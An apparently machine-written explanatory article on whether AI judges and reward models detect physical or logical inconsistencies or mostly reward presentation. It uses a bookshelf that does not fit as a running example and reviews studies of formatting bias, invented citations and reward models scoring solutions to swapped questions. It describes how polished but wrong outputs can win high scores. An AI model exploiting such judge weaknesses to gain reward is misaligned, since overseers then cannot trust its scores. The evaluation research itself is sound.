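# Do AI judges check whether a design is physically consistent, or only how well it is presented?

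## What model-based judges are and what a global physical error is

A model-based judge is an AI model that grades another system's output with a verdict or score. Developers use such judges for essays, computer code, engineering specifications, simulations, images and videos because human graders are slow and costly, and for much of this material no simple program can tell a good output from a bad one. Unlike most essays, a design must have parts that fit together and work in the physical world. A bracket can come with a clear drawing and a confident description and still break under its load. Whether a judge detects such a flaw depends on the kind of model it is, the input it receives and what its developers ask it to do.

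### How a judge arrives at a score

An LLM judge is an ordinary large language model with a grading prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) set out the basic methods: the model either picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer, and the developer may add a reference solution in both cases. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) still describes current practice as a choice between these two methods. The developer puts the task, the answers and the instructions into one prompt, and the model writes a short assessment that ends with a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. One widely copied prompt, reprinted in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lists six factors for the judge to consider: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. A judge can form a view on every factor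 except accuracy without checking whether anything in the answer is true.

Many developers now replace such general instructions with a rubric, a list of separate criteria. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) computes the score as a weighted average:

score = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each a is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not, and each w is the criterion's weight. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives the judge the whole answer but only one criterion per call, and instructs it to judge nothing else.

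A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text, grades in much the same way. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the model receives an image, a question and a candidate answer, and produces a score from 1 to 5. When the model writes the score, it has a probability for each of the five digits. A developer can read these probabilities as a rough sign of how settled the score is.

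A reward model is built differently. Its developers take a language model and add a small final layer that turns the model's internal state at the last word of an answer into a single number, r. They train it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training a reward model raises the probability it assigns to the choices people made. Only the difference between two scores matters, and truth affects training only to the extent that the raters noticed it and cared about it. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole, and the user combines the step scores, for instance by taking their mean or minimum. These types now overlap. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) separates reward models that output only a number from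 "generative" ones, which closely resemble LLM judges, and lists examples of both for images and video.

### Where the scores go

Benchmarks are the most visible use of model-based judges. *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026), for example, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro alongside human graders to grade generated images and videos of physical interactions. Some projects use a judge instead of a physics simulator.

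Judges also decide when an AI agent has finished its work. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents a developer feature in which the user writes a rubric and a separate grader checks the agent's files against it, one criterion at a time. If a criterion fails, the agent receives the grader's explanation and tries again, for up to three rounds by default. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) presents the benefit as output that is good enough without a person reviewing each attempt. A fault that the grader misses may therefore reach the user without any person having checked for it.

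The third use is training, in which the system produces several answers, the judge scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *PrismaCoder* (2026) does this for programs that draw pictures. It runs each program, gives zero to any that fails to run or render, and has a judge score the code and the picture of the rest. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a mixture of rule-based checkers for logic and code, model-based verifiers for science problems, and a rubric judge for research reports.

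How much wrong scores harm training is disputed. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but concedes that rubric rewards depend strongly on verifier quality. Scattered errors may well average out over many examples. A judge that misses the same kind of clash every time is more worrying, because training then rewards designs with the clash as readily as designs without it.

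### A shelf that does not fit

Consider a specification for a bookshelf, neatly laid out under headings. The paragraph on overall size gives an outside width of 900 mm. The paragraph on layout gives three bays side by side, each with a clear width of 300 mm. The parts list has four upright panels, each 18 mm thick, one for each end and two to divide the bays. Every line is reasonable, and a carpenter would find nothing odd in any of them. But the parts need

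3 × 300 mm + 4 × 18 mm = 972 mm,

which is 72 mm more than the shelf has. Reading the 300 mm as the distance between the centres of neighbouring panels does not rescue it, because the total is then 918 mm. To keep the outside width and equal bays, the designer would have to narrow each bay to 276 mm.

The specification has local polish, meaning qualities that a reader can see in one part at a time, such as formatting, fluency, a confident tone or, in a picture, clean rendering. It lacks global consistency, the property that all parts of an output can be true, or can exist, together. A global physical error is a failure of this kind in a physical object or scene. Likewise, in a drawing of an impossible figure, every corner looks right but the whole could not be built. A design is feasible only if it satisfies every mandatory constraint at once.

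To detect the problem, a judge has to collect the outside width, the bays and the panels from three different places, add up the widths of the parts that stand side by side, and compare the total with the outside width. The document doesn't state that these widths add up, so the judge has to supply that rule itself. These steps are easy, but a judge that goes from top to bottom and checks whether each line is clear and sensible will never do them.

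A rubric can make matters worse by averaging a fatal error with criteria the design meets. Suppose a rubric for the shelf has five equally weighted criteria: the specification states the outside width, the bay widths, the panel thickness and the material, and the dimensions fit together. A judge that catches the clash still gives 4 out of 5, or 0.8, which looks like a good mark even though nobody can build the shelf. Without the fifth criterion, the mark is 1.0. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) recommends its method wherever quality can be written as "weighted, locally checkable criteria". For the shelf, this requires somebody to foresee that the bay widths and panel thicknesses must add up to the outside width, and to make that a separate criterion, preferably one that can override the rest.

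### Three reasons for a miss

A judge that passes the shelf may have lacked the information to catch the error. If it saw only a rendered picture without dimensions, it could not have found the missing 72 mm. A judge's developers decide what it sees. *Rubric-Grounded RL* gives the judge a source passage that the system under training never gets. The physical-interaction benchmark mentioned above tells its judge to use only what is visible in the sample. That rule is sensible for a picture, but it leaves out weight, wall thickness and everything behind the front surface.

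The judge may also have had the information but lacked the ability to check it. A current language model can easily add seven widths, but reading them off a cluttered drawing is harder, and working out whether a loaded bracket will yield may take a numerical simulation. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) points out that judges that only read a response can struggle to verify mechanical, rule-like constraints, even when the rubric names them correctly. It proposes giving the judge tools so that it can run a check instead of estimating the result.

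The remaining possibility is that the judge could have found the fault but did not. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a question asks for the name of a park in a photograph. One answer is that the name cannot be seen, which is correct. The other gives an invented name and claims it appears on a bench. When asked the question directly, the model replies that the picture does not show the name, but when asked to judge the two answers, it prefers the invented one. Across the models tested, accuracy was 41 to 59 percentage points lower when the more informative answer was the wrong one. Removing the image made little difference, with GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark falling from 66.5% to 65.5%. These are older models and the percentages will not carry over to current ones, but in any model, the ability to answer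 a question and the use of that ability when grading need to be tested separately.

Text judges show the same gap. In one case from *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a Gemini judge acknowledged that a report's citations might be fictional but still rewarded the report for being specific.

A wrong verdict alone is not enough to tell which of these reasons caused it. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) presents a test that helps separate them. A simulator of simple grid worlds generates a run in which an agent succeeds. The researchers then make a small change to the world and replay the same actions, so that the run fails. A reliable judge should change its verdict between the two runs, but keep it when only the layout or drawing style changes. Other tasks check whether the model can read the scene.

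GPT-4o accepted 28% of the successful runs when the frames were on one composite sheet and 78% when the same content was shown as separate images. Qwen3-235B accepted 67% in either format and did not distinguish any matched pair. The sets were small (the rates are consistent with about eighteen runs per model), so only large differences are informative. The reading tasks also showed that a good part of the difficulty, varying by model, came from perception and from working out the goal of the run.

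For the shelf, an evaluator would give the judge every dimension. If the judge still passed the design, the evaluator would ask it directly whether three bays and four panels fit into 900 mm. A correct answer would show that the judge had approved the specification despite being able to check the fit.

### How researchers measure a judge

Every measure compares the judge's verdicts with a ground truth, meaning the reference verdict and whatever produces it. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match. Accuracy means little unless it is compared with the rate that guessing would achieve. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), the judge must pick the one correct answer from four, so chance is 25%, compared with 50% in the many similar tests that offer two answers. For verdicts of "accept" or "reject", the better comparison is a judge that gives every design the same verdict. If 90%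 of the designs are sound, accepting all of them is 90% accurate.

Accuracy also does not show the direction of a judge's errors. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models mark answers to very hard questions with the verified answer in front of them. Average accuracy was 96.5%, though the reference labels came partly from the judges' own consensus, which inflates the figure somewhat. On items where nearly all judges agreed, GPT-5.5's mistakes were all wrongful rejections and Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all wrongful acceptances. For a bridge or a pressure vessel, the first kind of mistake rejects a sound design and the second accepts a faulty one. Few designs come with a verified answer for the judge to compare against.

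Two measures deal with wrongful acceptance, and they are easy to confuse:

- False positive rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs
- False acceptance share = wrong outputs accepted / all outputs accepted

The false acceptance share is the fraction of approved designs that are wrong. It depends on how many wrong designs were submitted as well as on the judge, whereas the false positive rate describes only the judge. The table applies a judge that accepts 90% of sound designs and 30% of wrong ones to three batches of 1,000 designs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses these error rates as an illustration.

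| Wrong designs in the batch | Sound designs accepted | Wrong designs accepted | False positive rate | False acceptance share | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 810 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 30% | 30 of 840 = 3.6% | 88% | 0.47 |
| 500 | 450 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 30% | 150 of 600 = 25% | 80% | 0.60 |
| 900 | 90 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 30% | 270 of 360 = 75% | 72% | 0.28 |

The judge is the same in every row. When most designs are sound, its approval is worth a good deal. When most are wrong, as can happen when a weak system attempts a hard engineering task, three approvals in four are mistaken. The raw pass rate misleads as well: in the last batch the judge passes 36% where only 10% deserve it. Lee and colleagues correct for this with a formula that needs the judge's two success rates, on sound outputs (sensitivity) and on wrong ones (specificity):

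true share of sound outputs = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the last row, this gives (0.36 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.10, the correct value. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore asks researchers to publish these rates with any score.

Cohen's kappa, in the last column, measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the formula:

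κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if each rater gave verdicts at its usual rates but independently of the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance level. Kappa changes with the mix of cases in the batch even when the judge stays the same. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out because on lopsided data it can fall sharply while raw agreement stays high. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, prefer the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 80% in every row of the table.

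When a judge gives a numerical score, researchers often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible pass mark. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen sound output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC measures only ordering, so a judge can have a fairly high AUC and still be useless at a fixed pass mark. Of the three judges that Kumar and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the human ranking most closely, but it gave the same mark as the human rater in only 32% of cases. All three tended to give marks near 3 to the worst answers, which the human rater had marked 1.

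### Why agreement with people is not enough

Most of these studies use human opinion as the ground truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly count a response as correct if people judge it correct. There is hardly a better standard for tone or helpfulness, but human opinion is a good standard for physical correctness only if the people had the means to check the physics.

Suppose three engineers skim the shelf specification and approve it, and the judge approves it too, even though the shelf is 72 mm too wide. They may all have missed the same sum, so their agreement shows only that the judge reads the page as the engineers do. The visual benchmark described earlier gives its judge the same prompt, image or video, and rubric that the human annotators receive. This makes the comparison fair, but neither the judge nor the annotators can report on a load or hidden joint that the picture does not show.

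Agreement among judges is even weaker evidence. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores of two small language models correlated at 0.53 with each other but at only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings. Both models also gave higher scores than the people did.

Human observers remain a reasonable reference for visible faults, such as a cup that passes through a table. For other faults, the ground truth has to come from a simulator that applies loads to the structure, a solver that tests the constraints together, a geometry program that measures the part, or an error that the researchers inserted themselves, rather than from a second reading of the same material.

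## Text judges shown the same content with better formatting

If two answers have the same content and differ only in layout, a judge's consistent preference for one must come from the layout. Soumik (2026) built such pairs in *Judging the Judges* to measure how strongly five language models respond to markdown, a notation that uses hash signs for headings and asterisks for bullets and bold type.

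### Markdown against plain prose

Soumik took 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, factual questions, instruction following and creative writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answer to each in two versions, one in markdown and one in plain prose. The judges could pick either version or declare a tie, and they received every pair in both orders so that a liking for the first answer would cancel out. The style bias is

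b = share of verdicts for markdown − share of verdicts for prose

The bias runs from −1 to +1, and ties count for neither side. A judge that never declared a tie and chose markdown 88 times in 100 would have a bias of 0.88 − 0.12 = +0.76.

Formatting bias was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On pairs of identical answers, no model's bias towards one position exceeded 0.04, but identical answers are easy to call a tie. When Soumik required the same verdict in both orders on 400 ordinary chat comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ties rose from 12 to 54, so order still mattered in some close cases.

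The preference for markdown was generally strongest on technical material. In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it in all twenty verdicts. In creative writing, Claude showed no preference and GPT-4o leaned towards prose (−0.45). Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to read. They may do the same for an engineering specification, and a judge prompted to choose the better document has some reason to reward a clear layout.

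Two human annotators, one of them Soumik, read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. They picked markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the AI judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time. With only 60 human verdicts, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the true human rate could be 70%, which is close to Llama's 73% but far from Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%. The annotators agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Two people are too few to show what readers in general prefer, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which rich formatting swayed human judges too.

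### A wrong answer with professional formatting

Soumik's markdown pairs had no correct choice, soYin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested something different in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*: whether a judge would prefer a well-formatted wrong answer to a plain correct one. They took 500 items from MR-GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems with correct and faulty solutions, and had a language model rewrite both solutions to each problem. It gave the faulty solution step headings, typeset equations and a boxed result, and turned the correct one into plain text. The model was told not to change the numbers or the mistakes, and the researchers checked 50 items by hand. The judge then had to say which answer was correct, without a reference solution.

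In one item, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the judge needs the total number of fruits. The plain solution is correct:

pears = 200 + 0.45 × 200 = 290, so the total is 200 + 290 = 490.

The formatted solution calculates 0.45 × 200 = 90, uses 90 as the number of pears, and puts a box around 90 + 200 = 290. Both calculations are correct, but George should have more pears than bananas, and the solution gives him 90 pears and 200 bananas. A reader can find the mistake only by checking the solution against the problem. The shelf that was 72 mm too wide had the same kind of mistake.

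Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer in 2.4% of the items, gpt-oss-120b in 4.8% and Gemma 4 26B in 8.8%. Yin and colleagues don't report scores for the same items with both solutions in plain text, so some of these mistakes may have nothing to do with formatting. The error rates are an upper limit on the mistakes that formatting caused, which for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 items in 500.

Invented citations misled the judges far more often. In a parallel test, the researchers used questions about common misconceptions and added made-up academic references to the false answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong in 21.2% of cases, gpt-oss-120b in 28.8% and Gemma in 49.0%, which is no better than guessing. A lack of factual knowledge probably doesn't explain Claude's result, because it was wrong in only 1.0% of cases on questions from the same source when the false answers had a confident tone and the true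 ones a hesitant tone. A judge can't rerun a cited study the way it can recount the pears. It would have the same difficulty with a specification that mentions a non-existent load test.

### Eighteen judges before and after the change

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, do compare verdicts before and after a change of presentation. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. For the formatting test, a language model strips the attractive formatting from the better answer and adds it to the worse one, keeping the rest as close to the original as possible. The measure is

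bias sensitivity rate = right verdicts that turn wrong after the change / all verdicts that were right before it

The benchmark covers twelve cues, including length, citations, confident tone, answer order and the author's stated gender or race. Of the 18 judges, 11 are language models that write a verdict and 7 are reward models. Over all the cues that applied to each judge, the share of right verdicts lost ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a small model trained specially for grading. For formatting alone, the range was 12.2% for Kimi K2 to 61.9% for Auto-J-13B, another specialist grader. All four specialist graders lost more than a third of their right verdicts on the formatting test, and the reward models lost between 20% and 50%.

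Accuracy on the original pairs was a poor predictor of how often new formatting would overturn a judge's correct verdicts. Two reward models each judged 82.2% of the unaltered formatting pairs correctly, but the new formatting overturned 20.4% of one model's correct verdicts and 35.2% of the other's.

The rate counts only changes for the worse, so it makes strong judges look worse than they are. Across all twelve cues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. Much of its 10.2% rate is inconsistency. Auto-J-13B changed 1,149 verdicts for the worse and 201 for the better, and its accuracy fell from 65.6% to 44.5%, which is below chance.

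Zhou and colleagues kept a reformatted pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the answer that people had chosen, which left 304 of 500 formatting pairs. This filter was meant to remove pairs whose meaning the rewriting had changed. But Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the strongest preference for markdown in Soumik's test, so the filter probably also removed some of the pairs in which formatting was most likely to sway a judge. The results may therefore understate the effect of formatting. Most of the judges are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the differences between them are more informative than any single figure.

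Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, compared an AI judge's internal state on an answer with its state on the same answer plus a surface cue, such as a famous model's name or a claim that most reviewers liked it. The difference lay along a few consistent directions. Shifting the judge's state along one of these directions biased its score for an answer without a cue, and shifting it the opposite way restored the fair score for an answer with a cue. Formatting was not among the seven cues they tested, so it may or may not work the same way.

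### Asking the judge to correct itself

The simplest remedy is a warning in the prompt. Yin and colleagues told the judge what formatting bias is and instructed it to grade the mathematics and ignore the presentation. They also tried "self-debiasing", which takes two further calls to the same model. In the first, the model is given its own choice and a description of the bias, and reasons step by step about whether the bias influenced the choice. In the second, it reads that analysis and chooses again. For comparison, they replaced the model's own analysis with one from a separate model that other researchers had trained to detect bias. The table gives the share of the 500 formatting items on which each judge chose the wrong answer.

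| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Separate bias detector | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 5.4% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 8.8% | 9.2% | 11.4% | 4.4% |

Self-debiasing removed between a third and a half of the mistakes. The warning and the separate detector, whose training had not included formatting, each made every judge very slightly worse. Claude's gain from self-debiasing was four items, too few to support a strong conclusion, and it disappeared when the critique covered bias in general instead of naming formatting.

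With invented citations, the warning worked better than self-debiasing, the reverse of the earlier result. Of Claude Opus 4.6's 106 mistakes, the warning corrected 62 and self-debiasing corrected 28. In one case that self-debiasing failed to correct, the question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. The model wrote in its critique that the paper was fraudulent, but concluded that the judge had picked the answer for its relevance and so there was no bias to correct. The critique examines why the judge chose an answer rather than whether the answer is true.

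Soumik found that step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced the judges' preference for markdown from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. With a more elaborate prompt that added a scoring rubric, Claude's preference was +0.73. Soumik's simplest recommendation is to put all answers into the same format before judging, which removes the formatting cue but does not help the judge find errors.

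Developers who can retrain the judge can reduce its bias more effectively. Zhou and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on examples in which the worse answer had the attractive features. This cut the model's bias sensitivity rate from 26.9% to 10.8% and barely changed its accuracy on unaltered pairs.

### High accuracy, with and without an answer key

However, current judges do not seem helpless when an answer is neatly presented. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured an average accuracy of 96.5% for ten recent models. They tried 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, and the worst still reached 92.7%. All 60 gave the same verdict on 429 of the 600 answers. Lower reasoning effort made no real difference.

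Those judges had the verified answer, though, so they mostly had to decide whether two results matched, and formatting has little influence on that. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that judges perform better with a reference answer, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without one tend to give wrong answers too much credit. But the judges in the pears test had no answer key, and even the weakest was right 91% of the time. On short problems that they can solve themselves, recent models mostly judge correctly despite the formatting.

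Overall accuracy can also hide a shift towards accepting answers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when judges shown an image, a question and an answer were also given a plausible explanation, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by about 13 percentage points on average. They also rejected fewer correct answers, so overall accuracy barely changed.

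### Liking the format and missing the contradiction

A judge that prefers the markdown version of two equal answers may simply be using layout to break a tie, since there is no difference in content for it to miss. Soumik's data suggest that this is common. The same five judges also graded 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which preferred markdown most strongly, were the most accurate, at 83.5% and 80.0%. GPT-4o, which had almost no such preference, reached 73.4%. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a judge can prefer markdown and still grade accurately.

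Suppose an evaluator takes two designs for the bookshelf, one that fits together and one that is 72 mm too wide, and writes a plain and a polished specification for each. Three imaginary judges mark the four specifications out of ten.

| Judge | Sound, plain | Sound, polished | Too wide, plain | Too wide, polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 |

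A comparison that holds content equal, like Soumik's, shows a style bias in judges A and C but not in B. However, A detects the clash every time, while B never detects it and would approve every shelf despite passing any test of formatting bias.

The wrong-but-formatted test compares the first column with the last. Judge A chooses correctly, C chooses the shelf that does not fit, and B can only guess, so this test, by Yin and colleagues, comes closer than the markdown comparison to showing that a judge misses a contradiction. A wrong choice could still come from either B's problem or C's, and separating them would require comparing the two plain versions as well. JudgeBiasBench includes that before-and-after comparison, but its reference is human preference. Its rate also excludes pairs the judge initially got wrong, so a judge like B, which misses the clash in any format, contributes little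 to it.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately exclude cases where a judge misjudges the content itself, such as preferring the answer that the square root of 36 is 7. They call these judgment errors, not biases. Other researchers count the failure to notice faulty reasoning as a separate bias called "fallacy oversight", according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. A missed physical contradiction can be either a judgment error or a bias, and better formatting is only one possible cause.

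Even the pears test is easier than reviewing a real design. The wrong solution contradicts a single sentence in a short problem, the prompt covers only correctness, and the judge can compare the wrong solution with the correct one beside it. A reviewer of a real design usually has one document and no sound version to compare it with. Harder tests change the problem so that a good solution no longer fits it, or use a program to check whether a highly rated design is feasible.

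## Reward models shown a solution that no longer fits its problem

If the numbers in a question change and the solution stays the same, each step may still follow from the one before, but the answer is wrong. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used this to test reward models trained on mathematics, whose scores should equal the probability that a solution is correct given its question.

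### The same solution under a different question

A language model wrote 32 solutions to each question, and a reward model gave each solution a score, r. The researchers then deleted the question, swapped it with another, or replaced its numbers with random ones. They left the solution unchanged, had the reward model score it again, r*, and measured the size of the change, |r − r*|.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, similar test and gives an example. Jeff lives 3 miles from his job and walks there and back 5 times a week, and the problem is to find how far he walks each week. The solution calculates 3 + 3 = 6 miles a day, then 6 × 5 = 30 miles a week. In the altered question, the distance is 8 miles and he makes the round trip 7 times a week, so the correct answer is (8 + 8) × 7 = 112. The old solution still gives 30, and its arithmetic is correct.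 To find the error, a judge has to compare the 3 and the 5 with the question, just as it has to compare the parts of the bookshelf with the outside width.

Deleting the question changed the scores least, swapping it had a moderate effect, and changing its numbers had the largest, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Xu and colleagues present these results only as distribution plots for one small model, without averages. Another of their experiments, in which a reward model picks the best of eight solutions, shows the practical effect more clearly. The table gives the percentage of correct picks, averaged over four datasets. The Skywork models chose among solutions written by a strong mathematics model, and the Llama models among solutions written by a weak general one.

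| Reward model | No reward model | Real question | Question deleted | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B (process) | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Skywork 7B (process) | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 8B (whole solution) | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B (process) | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The reward models kept most of their usefulness when the question was removed, but three of the four were no better than having no reward model when they were given the wrong question. The share of the gain that was lost by removing the question depended on the dataset. On GSM8K, the Llama model that scores whole solutions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 74.7% with the question and to 68.6% without it. On the much harder OlympiadBench, it raised accuracy from 7.7% to 12.4% with the question but only to 9.6% without it, so more than half of the gain was lost. The Skywork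 models added only about two points even with the question, so there was little gain to lose.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent. That conclusion is right if a score hardly moves when the question is swapped or renumbered, because the solution is still coherent but the model has not checked it against the given facts. Deleting the question provides weaker evidence, because solutions usually repeat the facts they use. Jeff's solution includes the 3 miles, so a careful human marker could also grade it fairly well without the question. Changing the question's numbers has a large effect on scores, which suggests that the models do compare the solution with the question when there is one. However, |r − r*| measures only the size of the change, so a rise in score would count the same as a fall.

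### Two process reward models compared

Tiwari and colleagues took solutions from ProcessBench, a collection in which people have marked the errors, and had GPT-4o make the alterations. They then recorded how much the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose or fell for two process reward models of similar size, one from Qwen and one from Skywork. A good judge would ignore rewording and give a much lower score when the solution no longer fits the problem. The table shows the average changes.

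| Alteration | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Question deleted | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Question swapped | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Rewording changed the score by less than 0.1 for the vast majority of solutions. Both models were steadier in this respect than many of the text judges that favoured better formatting.

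The paper's text and averages are inconsistent on swapped questions. According to the text, Skywork's model reliably penalised the mismatch, typically lowering the score by about 0.8, while Qwen's largely missed it and kept its scores high. But Skywork's average drop was only 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most a fifth of its scores can have fallen by 0.7 or more. This makes it unclear which model handles swapped questions better. Both the text and the averages are consistent with Qwen's model often giving a high score to the solution of a different problem.

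Qwen's model may look for the first wrong step, which could explain why it would catch a changed number but miss a changed question. When the question puts Jeff's work 8 miles away, the step that uses 3 miles contradicts it. When the question is about the length of a red rope, nothing in it contradicts the statement that Jeff walks 6 miles a day, so each step is acceptable even though the solution as a whole is irrelevant.

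General reward models, trained on ordinary chat, are good at noticing an irrelevant answer. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored responses under their own prompt and under four random ones. Two Skywork reward models gave the highest score to the true pairing in 99% and 98% of cases, where chance is 20%. A wrong prompt lowered the score by an average of 3.16 standard deviations for one model and 3.60 for the other, but by only 2.16 and 2.55 when it was for a related task. The penalty may be smaller still for a specification with one altered dimension, which is much closer to the original than a related task is.

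### Proofs that a compiler rejects

Lean 4 is a language for writing mathematical proofs as code, and its compiler accepts a proof only if every step is valid. In *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) used Lean 4 to build 250 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect proof of the same theorem. They want judges for such proofs because the compiler gives no partial credit. A proof that fails at the last step scores zero, just like a hopeless one.

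There are 50 pairs for each of five kinds of error:

- Minimal change: one small edit to a correct proof. For example, a rule that derives a < c from a < b and b < c receives the two facts in the wrong order.
- Misleading comments: a failed proof by another AI model, with added comments that defend its reasoning.
- Python: a Python program in place of a Lean proof.
- Typical mistake: an error common in AI-written proofs, such as citing 0 + n = n where the step needs n + 0 = n.
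- Verbose: a long proof with many sophisticated steps that does not work.

All the models tested are language models that give a verdict or a score when prompted. In the main test, the judge sees both proofs twice, with the order swapped the second time, and succeeds only if it chooses the correct one both times, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives the success rates of two general models and two that their developers trained as judges.

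| Error | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Selene-1-70B | CompassJudger-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal change | 46 | 26 | 44 | 28 |
| Misleading comments | 52 | 40 | 44 | 34 |
| Python | 72 | 38 | 96 | 100 |
| Typical mistake | 50 | 46 | 18 | 12 |
| Verbose | 60 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Overall | 59.8 | 39.7 | 44.4 | 35.2 |

(The overall figures for Claude and GPT-5.2 are higher than the average of their five rows. They match a total of 234 pairs instead of 250.)

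Claude Opus 4.5 did best. When it scored each proof separately, it gave the correct one the higher score in 70.1% of pairs. CompassJudger recognised every Python program but almost never chose correctly when the wrong proof was long and elaborate. Spotting Python requires no understanding of the proof, and the Python pairs are also the only ones in which the compiler did not check the wrong answer.

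The two models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.5's choice depended on which proof came first in 35% of pairs, and it chose the wrong proof, which does not compile, in both orders in only about 5%. CompassJudger chose the wrong proof regardless of order in 41% of pairs.

Specialised theorem provers did worst. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which writes Lean proofs, chose correctly in both orders only 9.4% of the time, mostly because it nearly always picked the first proof. It did not apply its proving ability when judging, much like the vision-language model that could read a photograph but ignored it when grading. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote most of the errors, which may have made them easier or harder for it to recognise.

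### Planted and natural errors

Most of these wrong proofs contain errors that a model inserted on request. Planted errors are convenient because the researcher knows they exist and often where they are. But they may be easier to find than accidental errors, which the model did not detect as it wrote. A model told to insert a mistake will probably choose one it can detect, and a similar model may detect it too.

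*RewardBench 2* provides some direct evidence. The researchers collected two kinds of wrong answers for its questions on factual accuracy: ones that models had given naturally and ones from models instructed to include subtle errors. Reward models did worse on the natural errors. The paper gives no figures for the difference and does not make the comparison for mathematics.

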